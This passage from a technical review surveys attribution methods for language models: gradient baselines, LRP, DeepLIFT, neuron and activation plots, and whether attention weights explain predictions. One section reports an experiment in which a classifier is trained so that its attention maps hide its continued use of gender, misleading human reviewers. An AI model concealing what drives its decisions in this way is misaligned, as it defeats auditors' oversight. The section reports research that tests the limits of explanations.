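A common alternative is to repeat the mask token, which stands for a hidden word in the training of models such as BERT. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues for it in diffusion language models, which learn to write by filling in masked positions. These models therefore learn to treat the mask token as a lack of information about a position. GPT-type chatbots are not trained this way. For them, zero vectors and padding tokens, which fill unused space, are out-of-distribution inputs, unlike anything in training, so the model has not learned to treat them as the absence of a word.

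The mask token does not remove the problem entirely. The paper describes the path from mask to word as a series of states the model was trained on, but masked-word training seems to include only the two endpoints. An embedding halfway between the mask and "awful" is neither a mask nor a word. Sarpong and Commey warn that training has not constrained the gradients where a path leaves the region of the training data.

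*Real Images, Worse Judgments* builds its baseline for a prompt by keeping the fixed template around the user's message and replacing only the message, with padding or with the token that marks the end of a text. The scores then measure what the message added to an otherwise identical prompt, and the template's own words receive no credit. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that users choose a baseline by asking what they want to measure differences against, and in some cases average over several. For DNA sequences, they shuffled each sequence repeatedly and used the shuffled copies as baselines. Arras and colleagues left integrated gradients out of their comparison partly because someone trying to understand a new prediction cannot tell which baseline is best.

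### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, needs neither a path nor an explicit baseline. Bach and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to score pixels. It starts with the output score, which it calls relevance, and divides it among the units of the last layer, then among those of the layer before, until it reaches the input. The backward pass resembles backpropagation but follows its own rules. For an ordinary layer, Arras and colleagues give the rule

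*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ [*z*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ / (*z*ⱼ + *ε*·sign(*z*ⱼ))] × *R*ⱼ,

where *z*ᵢ is the output of unit *i*, *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to unit *j*, *z*ⱼ is the total that unit *j* received and *R*ⱼ is that unit's relevance. In other words, each unit gets relevance in proportion to what it supplied. If two inputs supplied 0.3 and 2 to a unit with a relevance of 4, they get 0.52 and 3.48.

The small number *ε* limits the relevance scores when a unit's inputs nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 5 and −4.9 to a unit with a relevance of 1, dividing by their sum of 0.1 gives them relevances of 50 and −49. Adding *ε* = 0.1 to the sum reduces these to 25 and −24.5, which add up to 0.5 instead of 1. Apart from such losses, the total relevance is the same at every layer as long as the network has no biases, since biases also receive a share.

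A network can compute the synonyms' score as 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂). When both words are present, the max term is 0, so the output comes entirely from the constant 1. LRP therefore assigns the whole score to the constant and nothing to either word. This agrees with *Not Just a Black Box*, which shows that the basic form of LRP reduces to gradient×input in networks built only from straight-line pieces, like this one, and so has the same trouble with saturation.

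DeepLIFT, proposed by Shrikumar and colleagues, avoids this by running the network on both the input and a reference, then dividing the change in output among the input words. Adding the two words to the reference changes the inner part from 1 to 0 and the output from 0 to 1. The change in the inner part explains the whole change in the output, and the two words caused it equally, so each gets half a point. DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass, while integrated gradients needs one for every step.

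A drawback of DeepLIFT is that its scores can depend on how the network carries out a calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues describe two networks that give the same output for every input. For inputs of 3 and 1, both output 1. DeepLIFT gives the inputs scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in one network and 2 and −1 in the other, while integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both. Someone who wants to know how a particular network reached its answer may not consider this a fault.

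LRP needs extra rules for transformers because they multiply numbers that both depend on the input. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) was an early adaptation of LRP to transformers, but it measured the importance of attention heads and did not trace relevance back to the words. Arras and colleagues describe the later development. In 2022 Ali and colleagues treated the attention weights as constants. If a weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4 and the result has a relevance of 2, the value gets all of that relevance. A word that only helped determine the attention weight gets none from this product. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, splits the relevance equally between the value and the attention weight, then traces the weight's half back to the words that produced the weight.

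AttnLRP uses gradient×input for the softmax that produces the attention weights, and this step does not preserve the total relevance. A softmax has a nonzero output even when all its inputs are zero (three raw scores of 0 give three weights of ⅓), and that part of the output cannot be attributed to any input.

LRP has been awkward to use because it replaces the standard backward pass. Arras and colleagues found that changing a few operations, without altering the model's output, makes ordinary backpropagation produce the LRP scores. Their version of AttnLRP ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the existing software. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the record of operations that software already keeps for backpropagation. The aim is to handle any model without writing rules for its particular design.

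### Versions for large language models

With a chatbot, a user must first choose which score to explain. If a model answers "7" when the right answer is "8", a map of the score for "7" may mostly highlight words indicating that the answer is a number, which raised the score for "8" just as much. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applies AttnLRP to the difference between the scores of two candidate tokens to study why models fail on realistic tests. A word that adds 2 to both scores cancels out, so the map shows which words favoured one answer over the other.

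*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) presents gradient methods for three targets: the score the model gives one token, its probabilities for all tokens, and how uncertain it is. The uncertainty method can reveal a word that makes the model surer of its most likely answer without changing that answer. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues used the methods to look for political bias and to study how models translate phrases.

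Other variants try to fix the gradient itself. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, start from the problem that a gradient can be zero while a larger change to the input would still alter the output. Their score for a token is

*M* × (*βS* + *γI*).

*M* measures how much information can flow from the token to the prediction through the attention layers. *S* is based on second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes. *I* is the change in the model's predictions when the token is masked, and *β* and *γ* set the balance between *S* and *I*. A complete table of second derivatives for 1,000 tokens, each represented by 4,000 numbers, would have 16 trillion entries, so HETA estimates *S* from random samples.

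Second derivatives probably do not solve saturation. Pramanik and colleagues illustrate saturation with the function log(1 + *e*ᶻ), which is almost flat when *z* is very negative. At *z* = −10, its gradient and second derivative are both about 0.000045. In the two-synonym model, both are exactly 0. Masking one synonym also changes nothing, because the other is still there. HETA would therefore give "awful" and "terrible" zero each, as the plain gradient does.

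*DeltaTrace* (2026) returns to the idea behind DeepLIFT. It scores the same fixed response twice, once with the original text and once with chosen tokens replaced by end-of-text markers. It then works backwards through every operation, replacing the gradient with a slope calculated from the changes between the two runs. For the synonyms, the sum rises from 0 to 2 while the score rises from 0 to 1, so the slope is 0.5 and each word gets half a point. The scores are signed, so a map can show which words counted against the response. But the method still needs a reference text, and a row of end-of-text markers may be as unlike ordinary model input as a row of zeros.

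Generating a long answer adds another difficulty, because noise in the scores can accumulate over many tokens. Huang and Chan's method, Grad-ELLM, computes a map for each new token by combining gradients with attention. In each layer, token *i* gets

max(0, Σ*c* *w*c *λ*ᵢ *v*ᵢc),

where *v*ᵢc is one of the numbers that the attention mechanism reads from the token, *λ*ᵢ is a softened attention weight and *w*c is the gradient of the new token's score with respect to that number in the attention output. The method then adds up the layers. Because it replaces negative totals with zero, its maps cannot show that a word made the new token less likely.

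None of these has replaced the older methods. *GrAInS*, which uses attribution to decide how to adjust a model's internal numbers while it runs, found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it tried. *ABLE* (2026), which compares language models by their attribution scores, uses gradient×input in all its main experiments. *ABLE* has to score every token of every question for each answer option, and gradient×input needs only one forward and one backward pass per sample.

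## Plotting what is already inside the model: embeddings, activations and token probabilities

Gradient methods start from an output and work back to the words. Some displays skip this step and plot word embeddings, the outputs of units inside the network, or token probabilities, all of which the model computes anyway when it processes a text. These displays are quick to make and need no baseline, but on their own they do not measure how much a word contributed to a prediction.

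### Distance from the average word

In the paper with the three sentences about a movie, Li and colleagues also proposed a score that uses only the embeddings. It takes the average embedding of all the words in the sentence and measures how far each word lies from it. The score for number *j* in the embedding of word *i* is

(*e*ᵢⱼ − average of *e*ⱼ over the sentence)².

Here is an invented case with embeddings of two numbers, whose average is (−0.2, 0.2):

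| Word | Embedding | Squared differences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | (0.1, 0) | 0.09, 0.04 | 0.13 |
| hate | (−1.1, 0.8) | 0.81, 0.36 | 1.17 |
| the | (0, 0) | 0.04, 0.04 | 0.08 |
| movie | (0.2, 0) | 0.16, 0.04 | 0.20 |

"Hate" scores almost six times as high as any other word. Li and colleagues expected this pattern because training should make words that indicate sentiment different from other words. In their own map, which shows each number separately, the sentiment words stood out.

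The method only suits models that learn their embeddings from scratch for the task. Embeddings pretrained on general text reflect general meaning, so "submarine" might lie far from the other words of a review without affecting the model's prediction. Li and colleagues also questioned how well the scores show the way neighbouring words combine. An average doesn't depend on word order, so moving "not" from one clause to another would not change any word's score.

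A more basic limit is that the score doesn't use the model's output. Replacing every layer above the embeddings with a rule that always outputs "positive" would leave the score for "hate" at 1.17. The score also depends on the other words in the review. If a review contained only "Awful! Terrible!" and the two words had identical embeddings, both would lie exactly at the average and score zero.

### Phrases as points

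Embedding plots show which words or phrases the model represents in similar ways. Li and colleagues drew the sixty numbers representing each phrase as a row of coloured bars. Adding "a lot", "so much" or "incredibly" strengthened a few of the numbers. Adding a negation reversed some numbers, though less clearly.

They also used t-SNE, a procedure that plots long lists of numbers in two dimensions, keeping close neighbours together where possible. "Not good" and "not nice" appeared among the negative phrases. "Not bad" also lay closer to the negative phrases than to the positive ones, so the network had not simply learned to reverse a word's sentiment after "not".

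Whole sentences showed a similar asymmetry. Adding "but it is too long" to "I like the movie" moved the sentence towards the negative region, while adding a concession to "I hate the movie" barely moved it. This agrees with the very negative label for "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", which the plain recurrent network's gradient map had cast doubt on.

A two-dimensional plot loses most of the detail in sixty-dimensional vectors, and with t-SNE the distances between far-apart groups mean little. The plot also shows only where a sentence ended up, so to find out which word moved it there, a researcher has to plot several versions of the sentence and compare them.

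### Cells that keep track of quotation marks

An activation is the number that a unit in the network outputs for a given input. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) plotted activations along a text. They trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* or of the Linux source code. An LSTM's memory consists of cells, each holding one number. To plot a cell, they squeezed its number at each character into the range from −1 to 1 and coloured the character on a scale from red for −1 to blue for 1.

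Some cells had a clear pattern. One switched on inside quotation marks. Another started each line high and fell until the line ended, which would help the network predict when a new line was due. In the Linux code, one cell's value rose as the code became more deeply indented. The quotation cell stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters, although training had traced errors back over only 100 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that it learned from shorter quotations and then generalised.

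These plots show when a cell is active, but not whether the network uses it. Karpathy and colleagues found that their best LSTM predicted better than a statistical model limited to the previous 20 characters, especially for characters that depend on distant text. The LSTM therefore used long-range information, but the comparison does not show which cells supplied it. Switching off the quotation cell would be a more direct test of whether the network uses it. The published examples are also a selection, since most cells in such networks have no pattern that a person can name.

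Large activations can have small effects. A unit with an activation of 10 and a connection weight of 0.01 to a token's score adds 0.1 to that score, while a unit with an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 adds 3. For this reason, *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) lists the units that contributed most at each step of a prediction, which requires an added attribution step. Earlier tools listed the most active units.

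### Feature maps

Each filter in a convolutional network for text covers one or more words at a time and outputs a value at every position. These values make up the filter's feature map. Koupaee and Wang (2018), in *Analyzing and Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks in NLP*, plotted the feature maps and called this a "different yet simpler approach" than computing gradients. Their network had 100 filters, each one word wide, so the plot showed each word as a row of 100 coloured cells. They treated words with high values in many filters as important.

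Koupaee and Wang compared the two approaches by averaging the scores for each part of speech over all the test sentences. For positive and negative reviews, both methods ranked adjectives first, then adverbs, nouns and verbs. The full rankings of twelve word classes differed only near the bottom. This is weak evidence that the displays are interchangeable, because two methods could both score adjectives highly on average and still highlight different adjectives in a particular sentence.

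The plots helped explain some mistakes. The network labelled "A very average science fiction film" positive, and the plot pointed to "science", whose embedding lay close to those of positive words. In "A resonant tale of racism, revenge and retribution", the words for the story's subject outweighed "resonant", so the network labelled the sentence negative. Koupaee and Wang attributed about 40% of the errors to metaphors, such as a comparison of the film to canned tuna. A network whose filters cover only one word at a time is unlikely to interpret these correctly.

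A feature map can also highlight words that had no effect. After the filters, the network applies max-pooling, which keeps only each filter's highest value in the sentence. If a filter outputs 0.9 for "dull" and 0.8 for "slow", only the 0.9 reaches the next layer. A plot would colour both words strongly, although "slow" contributed nothing through that filter.

Even a value that survives max-pooling may not matter, because each filter passes on its highest value however low that is. In *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018) looked for a threshold to separate meaningful matches from accidental ones. For each filter, they chose the lowest value above which the network predicted the filter's favoured class at least 75% of the time. Setting everything below the thresholds to zero removed about 44% of the surviving values,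 and accuracy on film reviews rose slightly. A display of every phrase that survived max-pooling would therefore include many that the network did not need.

Jacovi and colleagues also found that one filter often detects several kinds of phrase. In a network for reviews of electronics, the same filter gave high scores to "still working perfect", "works as good" and "still holding strong", but the word that contributed most was in a different position in each. Filters also lowered the scores of related phrases that contained a negation. A list of a filter's top phrases can leave this out, because it doesn't include the phrases with lowered scores.

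### Two new signs of impoliteness

Despite these limits, looking at what activates a unit can lead to findings that researchers can test in other ways. In *Interpreting Neural Networks to Improve Politeness Comprehension*, Aubakirova and Bansal (2016) trained a convolutional network to classify requests between Wikipedia editors as polite or impolite. They compared it with a 2013 classifier whose hand-written features, such as thanks, greetings and direct questions, came from linguists' theories of politeness.

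For each unit in their network, Aubakirova and Bansal collected the requests that activated it most strongly and looked for what they had in common. Many of these clusters matched the existing list. For example, one contained compliments before a request, such as "nice work so far on your rewrite". Another was narrower than the listed feature and contained only thanks followed by "for".

Two kinds of cluster were new. One contained indefinite pronouns, as in "am i missing something here?", and the other contained emphatic punctuation, as in "helllo?????" Requests with emphatic punctuation averaged −0.71 on the 2013 study's politeness scale, which made it a stronger sign of impoliteness than anything on the old list, where the lowest average was −0.43. Requests with indefinite pronouns averaged −0.13.

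Aubakirova and Bansal then added both cues to the hand-built classifier. They also removed its older pronoun features, which had weaker activations and gradient scores in the network. They measured accuracy on Wikipedia and on requests from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites:

| Classifier | Wikipedia | Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of words only | 80.9% | 64.6% |
| Hand-built features | 82.6% | 65.2% |
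| Hand-built features, revised | 83.8% | 65.7% |
| Neural network | 85.8% | 66.4% |

On Wikipedia, the revision closed 1.2 points of a 3.2-point gap. About half of the improvement came from the two new cues and half from removing the old features, so the new cues account for roughly a fifth of the network's advantage.

A heat map alone could not have supported this conclusion. In one of the study's gradient maps, "somebody" had a fairly high score, but that could have been specific to that request. The clusters suggested a pattern across many requests, and the revised classifier confirmed that the pattern helps predict politeness. The test does not prove that the network relied on these cues.

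The team also plotted the embeddings of selected words before and after training. "Hi", "appreciate" and "great" moved closer together. The word "something" was near "why" and "what", which often begin blunt questions, and this was consistent with the new cluster. "Please" moved away from the polite words, perhaps because its effect depends on its position in the sentence.

### Does a neuron have one meaning?

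Clusters are less informative if a unit's strongest inputs look alike only because they come from the same source. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, treating each of the 768 numbers that represent a sentence in BERT's last layer as a neuron. The sentences with the highest values for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs in a collection of Quora questions, but descriptions of events on particular dates in a set of Wikipedia passages. In novels, they described people taking out objects such as a document or a walkie-talkie.

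Across four text collections, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. Bolukbasi and colleagues also sorted sentences by random mixtures of the 768 numbers. Two annotators both found a pattern in 82% of the top-ten lists for these random mixtures, 80% of those for real neurons, and 14% of lists of sentences drawn at random. A clear pattern in a top-ten list is therefore poor evidence that the neuron has a special role.

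This seems to happen because BERT places similar sentences close together and each text collection occupies its own region. The sentences farthest in any direction within a region are therefore likely to resemble one another. Bolukbasi and colleagues advise testing an interpretation on several collections. The politeness clusters came only from Wikipedia requests, and the revised features helped less on Stack Exchange.

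A related objection is that neurons mix unrelated concepts. Anthropic (2023) described a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores several concepts in each neuron. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, extra networks trained to convert activations into a longer list of features, with only a few active at once.

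Several studies in 2026 challenged this view. They examined the neurons (hidden units) of the small network inside each transformer layer, while Bolukbasi and colleagues examined the sentence representation, so both sets of findings could be right. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with these neurons as with sparse autoencoders.

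In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that presents its conclusion as a working hypothesis. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, which counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, about 90% had one main function, 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata argues that many apparent mixtures are extensions of a single idea. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". He acknowledges that the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still be counted, and on what qualifies as a single function.

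In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) approached the question through neurons' effects on the model's output. A neuron of this kind adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to the model's representation of a token. One neuron in a Llama model was active for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it raised the score for "John", as in John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. A plot of what activates a neuron can therefore suggest unrelated concepts even when the neuron's effect is simple. In the cases the researchers sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

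In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues tested how much weak activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few specialised subnetworks called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, which supports plotting strong activations and ignoring weak ones. They also found that most neurons have one dominant function, though they accept that some mix concepts.

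*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply from the research group inneratom-ai (2026), points out that even if every neuron had one clear meaning, nobody could look through all the plots needed to understand one prediction. The group measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token to keep their error from rising by more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest. The group has not yet tested the 90% figure but plans to do so with a labelling study.

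Others doubt the larger claim. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models.

The 2026 results make plotting single neurons more reasonable than it seemed in 2023, especially when a researcher checks both what activates a neuron and what it adds. Single neurons can also help detect harmful text. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that selected neurons generally did this better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

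### Colouring words by their probability

Software can run a language model over an existing text and colour each token by how likely the model considered it. Linus Lee made such a display for GPT-2 in the form of a video essay, which Willison, in *A token-wise likelihood visualizer for GPT-2*, recommends as a demonstration of how language models work. The usual measure of surprise is

surprise = −log₂(probability).

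In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the next word after "So long and thanks for" is "all" with probability 0.44, a surprise of 1.2, or "the" with probability 0.33, a surprise of 1.6. A token with a probability of 0.001 would have a surprise of 10.

The display shows where a text differs from the model's predictions, which can help find typing errors or unusual phrasing. It looks much like a saliency map, but the colour behind "all" describes the model's prediction at that position. A saliency map for the same prediction would colour the earlier words, "So long and thanks for", by how much each contributed to it.

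Surprising words also aren't necessarily important to a classifier. In "I saw it with my aunt in Ljubljana, and the acting was absolutely awful", "Ljubljana" would probably be the most surprising word, though it has no bearing on the reviewer's opinion. "Awful" is fairly predictable after "absolutely", but it would probably decide the label.

The logit lens converts the list of numbers at an intermediate layer into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. It can also convert what one part of a layer adds. Tufanov and colleagues used it on a small model completing a sentence about a war that began in 1732. One block in layer 10 raised the scores of numbers greater than 32, which would make the war end after it started. The display shows where this happens, but a reader still has to infer that the constraint came from "1732".

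## Attention weights as a substitute for saliency

Attention weights look like a ready-made saliency map because the usual LSTM classifier has one for each token. They are available as soon as the model has made its prediction, without a backward pass or a baseline. Results in machine translation also made them look trustworthy. Bastings and Filippova recall that when Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio plotted their translation system's attention weights, the weights often matched each output word with the source word it translated.

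Researchers soon used the weights to explain other systems. One study examined the weights on words such as "she" and "he" to check for gender bias in classifiers that guess people's occupations. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) quotes that study's reasoning that the weights "indicate which tokens are most predictive". Several teams began testing that idea in 2019 and reached conflicting conclusions.

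### From "attends to" to "caused"

People often describe a large attention weight on a word by saying that the model "attends to" the word, which is easily taken to mean that the word caused the output. That conclusion depends on at least three assumptions.

Using attention weights as saliency scores assumes that the state at each position, even deep in the network, still represents the input word at that position. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) calls this the token continuity assumption. In these classifiers, attention combines the states of the LSTM, and the state at "awful" also contains information from the words around it.

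For attention weights to substitute for saliency, a larger weight must also mean a larger contribution. Suppose "the" has a weight of 0.8 and a state that would give a score of 0.1 for negative sentiment by itself, while "awful" has a weight of 0.2 and a state that would give 3. "The" then contributes 0.08 and "awful" contributes 0.6. Similarly, in large language models, the first token of a text often has a large weight but adds very little to the result. *Contribution Weights* (2026) corrects for this by multiplying each weight by the relative size of the vector the token supplies and by how closely that vector's direction matches the combined result. In experiments that intervened on the models, these products identified critical tokens better than attention weights did.

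Finally, the output has to depend on how the weight is distributed. If an LSTM has spread the information from "awful" across "The acting is awful", each of the four states might give a score of 3 by itself. Since the weights add up to 1, the combined score is then 3 for any set of weights. The map could highlight "The" or "awful" without any change in the prediction.

### Changing the weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained bidirectional LSTMs with one attention layer on ten English datasets. The tasks were classifying texts, answering questions and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They compared the attention weights with two other scores for each word. The leave-one-out score is the change in output when the word is removed. The gradient score amounts to the absolute value of gradient×input, computed with the attention weights held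 fixed.

They measured agreement with Kendall's τ. Ignoring ties, this is the share of word pairs that two methods rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. Where the table gives a range, the average differed between classes:

| Dataset | LSTM: attention and gradients | LSTM: attention and leave-one-out | No mixing of words: attention and gradients |
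|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

A τ of 0.37 means that attention and gradients put about 68% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Jain and Wallace don't treat gradients as the truth, and they concede that many irrelevant words could add noise to τ. But gradients and leave-one-out scores usually agreed with each other much better than attention agreed with either, and noise alone would not explain that difference. The last column comes from a model that processes each embedding separately before attention combines them. Agreement was much higher for that model, so the disagreement probably arises in large part because the LSTM mixes information from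 different words.

Jain and Wallace then changed only the attention weights in each model. They shuffled the weights 100 times for each text and also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original map highlighted "waste", from "what a waste of time". They found weights that highlighted "was" instead and gave the same output of 0.01, and shuffling changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Many other texts gave similar results. The main exception was hospital notes that the model labelled as showing diabetes. A few words in such notes probably reveal the diagnosis, and reducing the weight on them did change the output.

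Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights show which states matter to the layers after attention, whatever information those states contain. They set chosen weights to zero and rescaled the others to add up to 1. For example, if the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, removing the first changes the others to 0.6 and 0.4. Their classifiers predicted the topics of questions and the star ratings of reviews.

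Removing the state with the largest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But it did not change the decision in the vast majority of cases, even in models whose final attention layer typically combined ten sentences or fewer. Some of these cases don't count against attention weights, because the input is redundant. If several sentences in a question are clearly about sport, the classifier can lose any one of them and still choose "Sports".

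Serrano and Smith therefore removed states one after another until the decision changed, and compared orders of removal, including one that followed the attention weights and one that followed the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In every model that mixed words before attention, the gradient order changed the decision sooner in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. Decisions took the most removals to change in models with recurrent layers, which can spread information across a whole text, and far fewer in models that mixed only neighbouring words. In models without any mixing, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better.

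### A reply with four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with gradients convincing but objected to Jain and Wallace's altered weights. A trained component computes the weights, and Jain and Wallace had overridden it separately for each text, so no model had produced the alternative maps. IMDB reviews in the data average 179 tokens, which the model reduces to one score, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that "existence does not entail exclusivity", meaning that attention can offer an explanation even if it isn't the only one.

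Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. In the simplest, they retrained the classifier with the same attention weight on every token. Equal weights reduced F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.902 to 0.879 for IMDB, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 for one set of news articles. F1 combines the share of true cases found with the share of reported cases that are right, and has a maximum of 1. If a classifier performs almost as well with equal weights, changing its attention weights without effect proves little, so they dropped both news datasets.

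They next trained eight copies of each model from different random starting values to see how much the weights vary by chance. The weights were stable on short film-review sentences, but for patients without diabetes they varied so much between copies that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights looked less remarkable.

The other two tests go together. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second LSTM, the adversary, to imitate the original's predictions with attention weights as different as possible. For each text it minimised

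difference in predictions − *λ* × difference in attention weights,

where *λ* sets how strongly training rewards different weights. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this produces a single model that must work on every text. They also trained a simple network that processes each word with no access to its neighbours, and supplied it with weights from elsewhere. If the weights identify useful words, they should help this network. Its F1 scores were:

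| Weights supplied | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film-review sentences | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original LSTM's weights helped the simple network more than weights it learned itself, so they contain information about which words indicate the label. The adversary's weights were usually much worse. But this test does not show whether the original model relied on the highlighted words, and neither does Denil and colleagues' test of their film-review summaries.

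The adversarial models also matched the original models' F1 scores with clearly different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter say this should give pause to anyone who expects attention to provide "one true, faithful interpretation". The result is weaker evidence against attention than it seems, because two LSTMs can reach the same predictions in different ways, and each attention map might be faithful to its own model. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as explanation depends on the kind of explanation wanted, plausible or faithful, and they recommend running tests like theirs on each model.

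### Hiding a word from the map

Pruthi and colleagues asked whether a developer could produce misleading weights on purpose. They chose a set of forbidden words and added a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = −*λ* log(1 − total weight on the forbidden words).

With *λ* = 1, a total weight of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, while a weight of 0.01 gives a penalty of 0.01. The model can therefore avoid nearly all of the penalty by moving its attention elsewhere, even if it still uses the words.

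One of their classifiers decided whether a short biography described a surgeon or another kind of physician. The team removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, so that gender became a useful clue, and then made the gender words forbidden:

| Bidirectional LSTM | Accuracy | Weight on gender words |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without gender words | 93.3% | – |
| Ordinary training | 96.4% | 50.3% |
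| Training with the penalty (*λ* = 0.1) | 96.4% | 0.08% |

The penalised model kept its full accuracy, so it must still have been using gender, although its attention map no longer showed this. Three graduate students reviewed 50 highlighted biographies from each model and judged that gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary model's predictions and none of the penalised model's. They rated the penalised model's highlights nearly as trustworthy as the ordinary model's, at 2.67 out of 4 compared with 3.00. There were only three judges, but they agreed almost perfectly.

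A simpler task, in which pronouns alone determined the label, helped explain how this works. When the team set the weights on all pronouns to zero after training, the LSTM was still right more than 99% of the time, because it had already copied the information into neighbouring states. A model with attention directly on the embeddings could not do this, and its accuracy fell to about 50%. During training, that model had instead lengthened the pronouns' embeddings, so that even a tiny weight let enough information through.

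The trick did not always work. In one sentiment task, the forbidden words made up the whole film review, which left the model only an irrelevant sentence to attend to. The LSTM lost much of its accuracy on this task, but BERT did not. Few developers would train a model this way by accident, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often ordinary attention maps mislead. It does undermine their use in audits, because a regulator who sees almost no weight on "she" cannot conclude that the system ignores gender.

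### Translation, and the case for going back to saliency

Most of these experiments used recurrent text classifiers, a limitation that *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* still noted in 2026. Attention may matter more in translation. Pruthi and colleagues tested an English-to-German system using BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. The system scored 24.4 with ordinary attention, 18.5 with equal weights and 14.9 with no attention. Equal weights caused a far smaller loss on IMDB reviews. Bastings and Filippova cite Vashishth and colleagues (2019), who objected to generalizing from classifiers for this reason.

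Even so, Bastings and Filippova report a 2019 finding by Ding and colleagues that saliency methods aligned words in translation better than attention did. One likely reason is again that the model mixes information between words. Serrano and Smith mention earlier work in which recurrent layers had shifted information to a neighbouring position, so the attention weights were off by one word.

In their 2020 position paper, Bastings and Filippova argued that researchers should go back to saliency methods. The goal of most papers in the debate was to find which input words mattered most to a prediction, and the intended user was usually a developer, who needs a faithful answer. Saliency methods address that question directly. They typically cover the whole computation, from the embeddings to the output, while attention weights describe one point in the middle, where the states may already contain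 information from several words. Bastings and Filippova find it ironic that researchers test attention against gradients when they could use the gradients themselves. Convenience is not much of an argument for attention either, since gradients are also easy to compute.

This argument is stronger against attention than it is for any particular saliency method, and Bastings and Filippova do not endorse one. A saliency map can cover the whole computation and still mislead, as the plain recurrent network's gradient map of "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" did. In *ICE* (2026), whether attention or gradients were more faithful depended on the model and the language.

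Bastings and Filippova also accept that attention may be the right choice for other purposes. They think studying what attention heads do is worthwhile in itself, and that some users may care less about faithfulness than about finishing their work. They cite Strout and colleagues (2019), who found that people finished a task faster with supervised attention than with ordinary or random attention.

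Researchers still use attention as an explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a system that predicts which laws apply to a legal case and explains its predictions with the attention weights on each sentence. Its developers accept Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument that attention can be one explanation among several, but they also remove the sentences with the highest weights to see whether the predictions change.

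### Attention saliency

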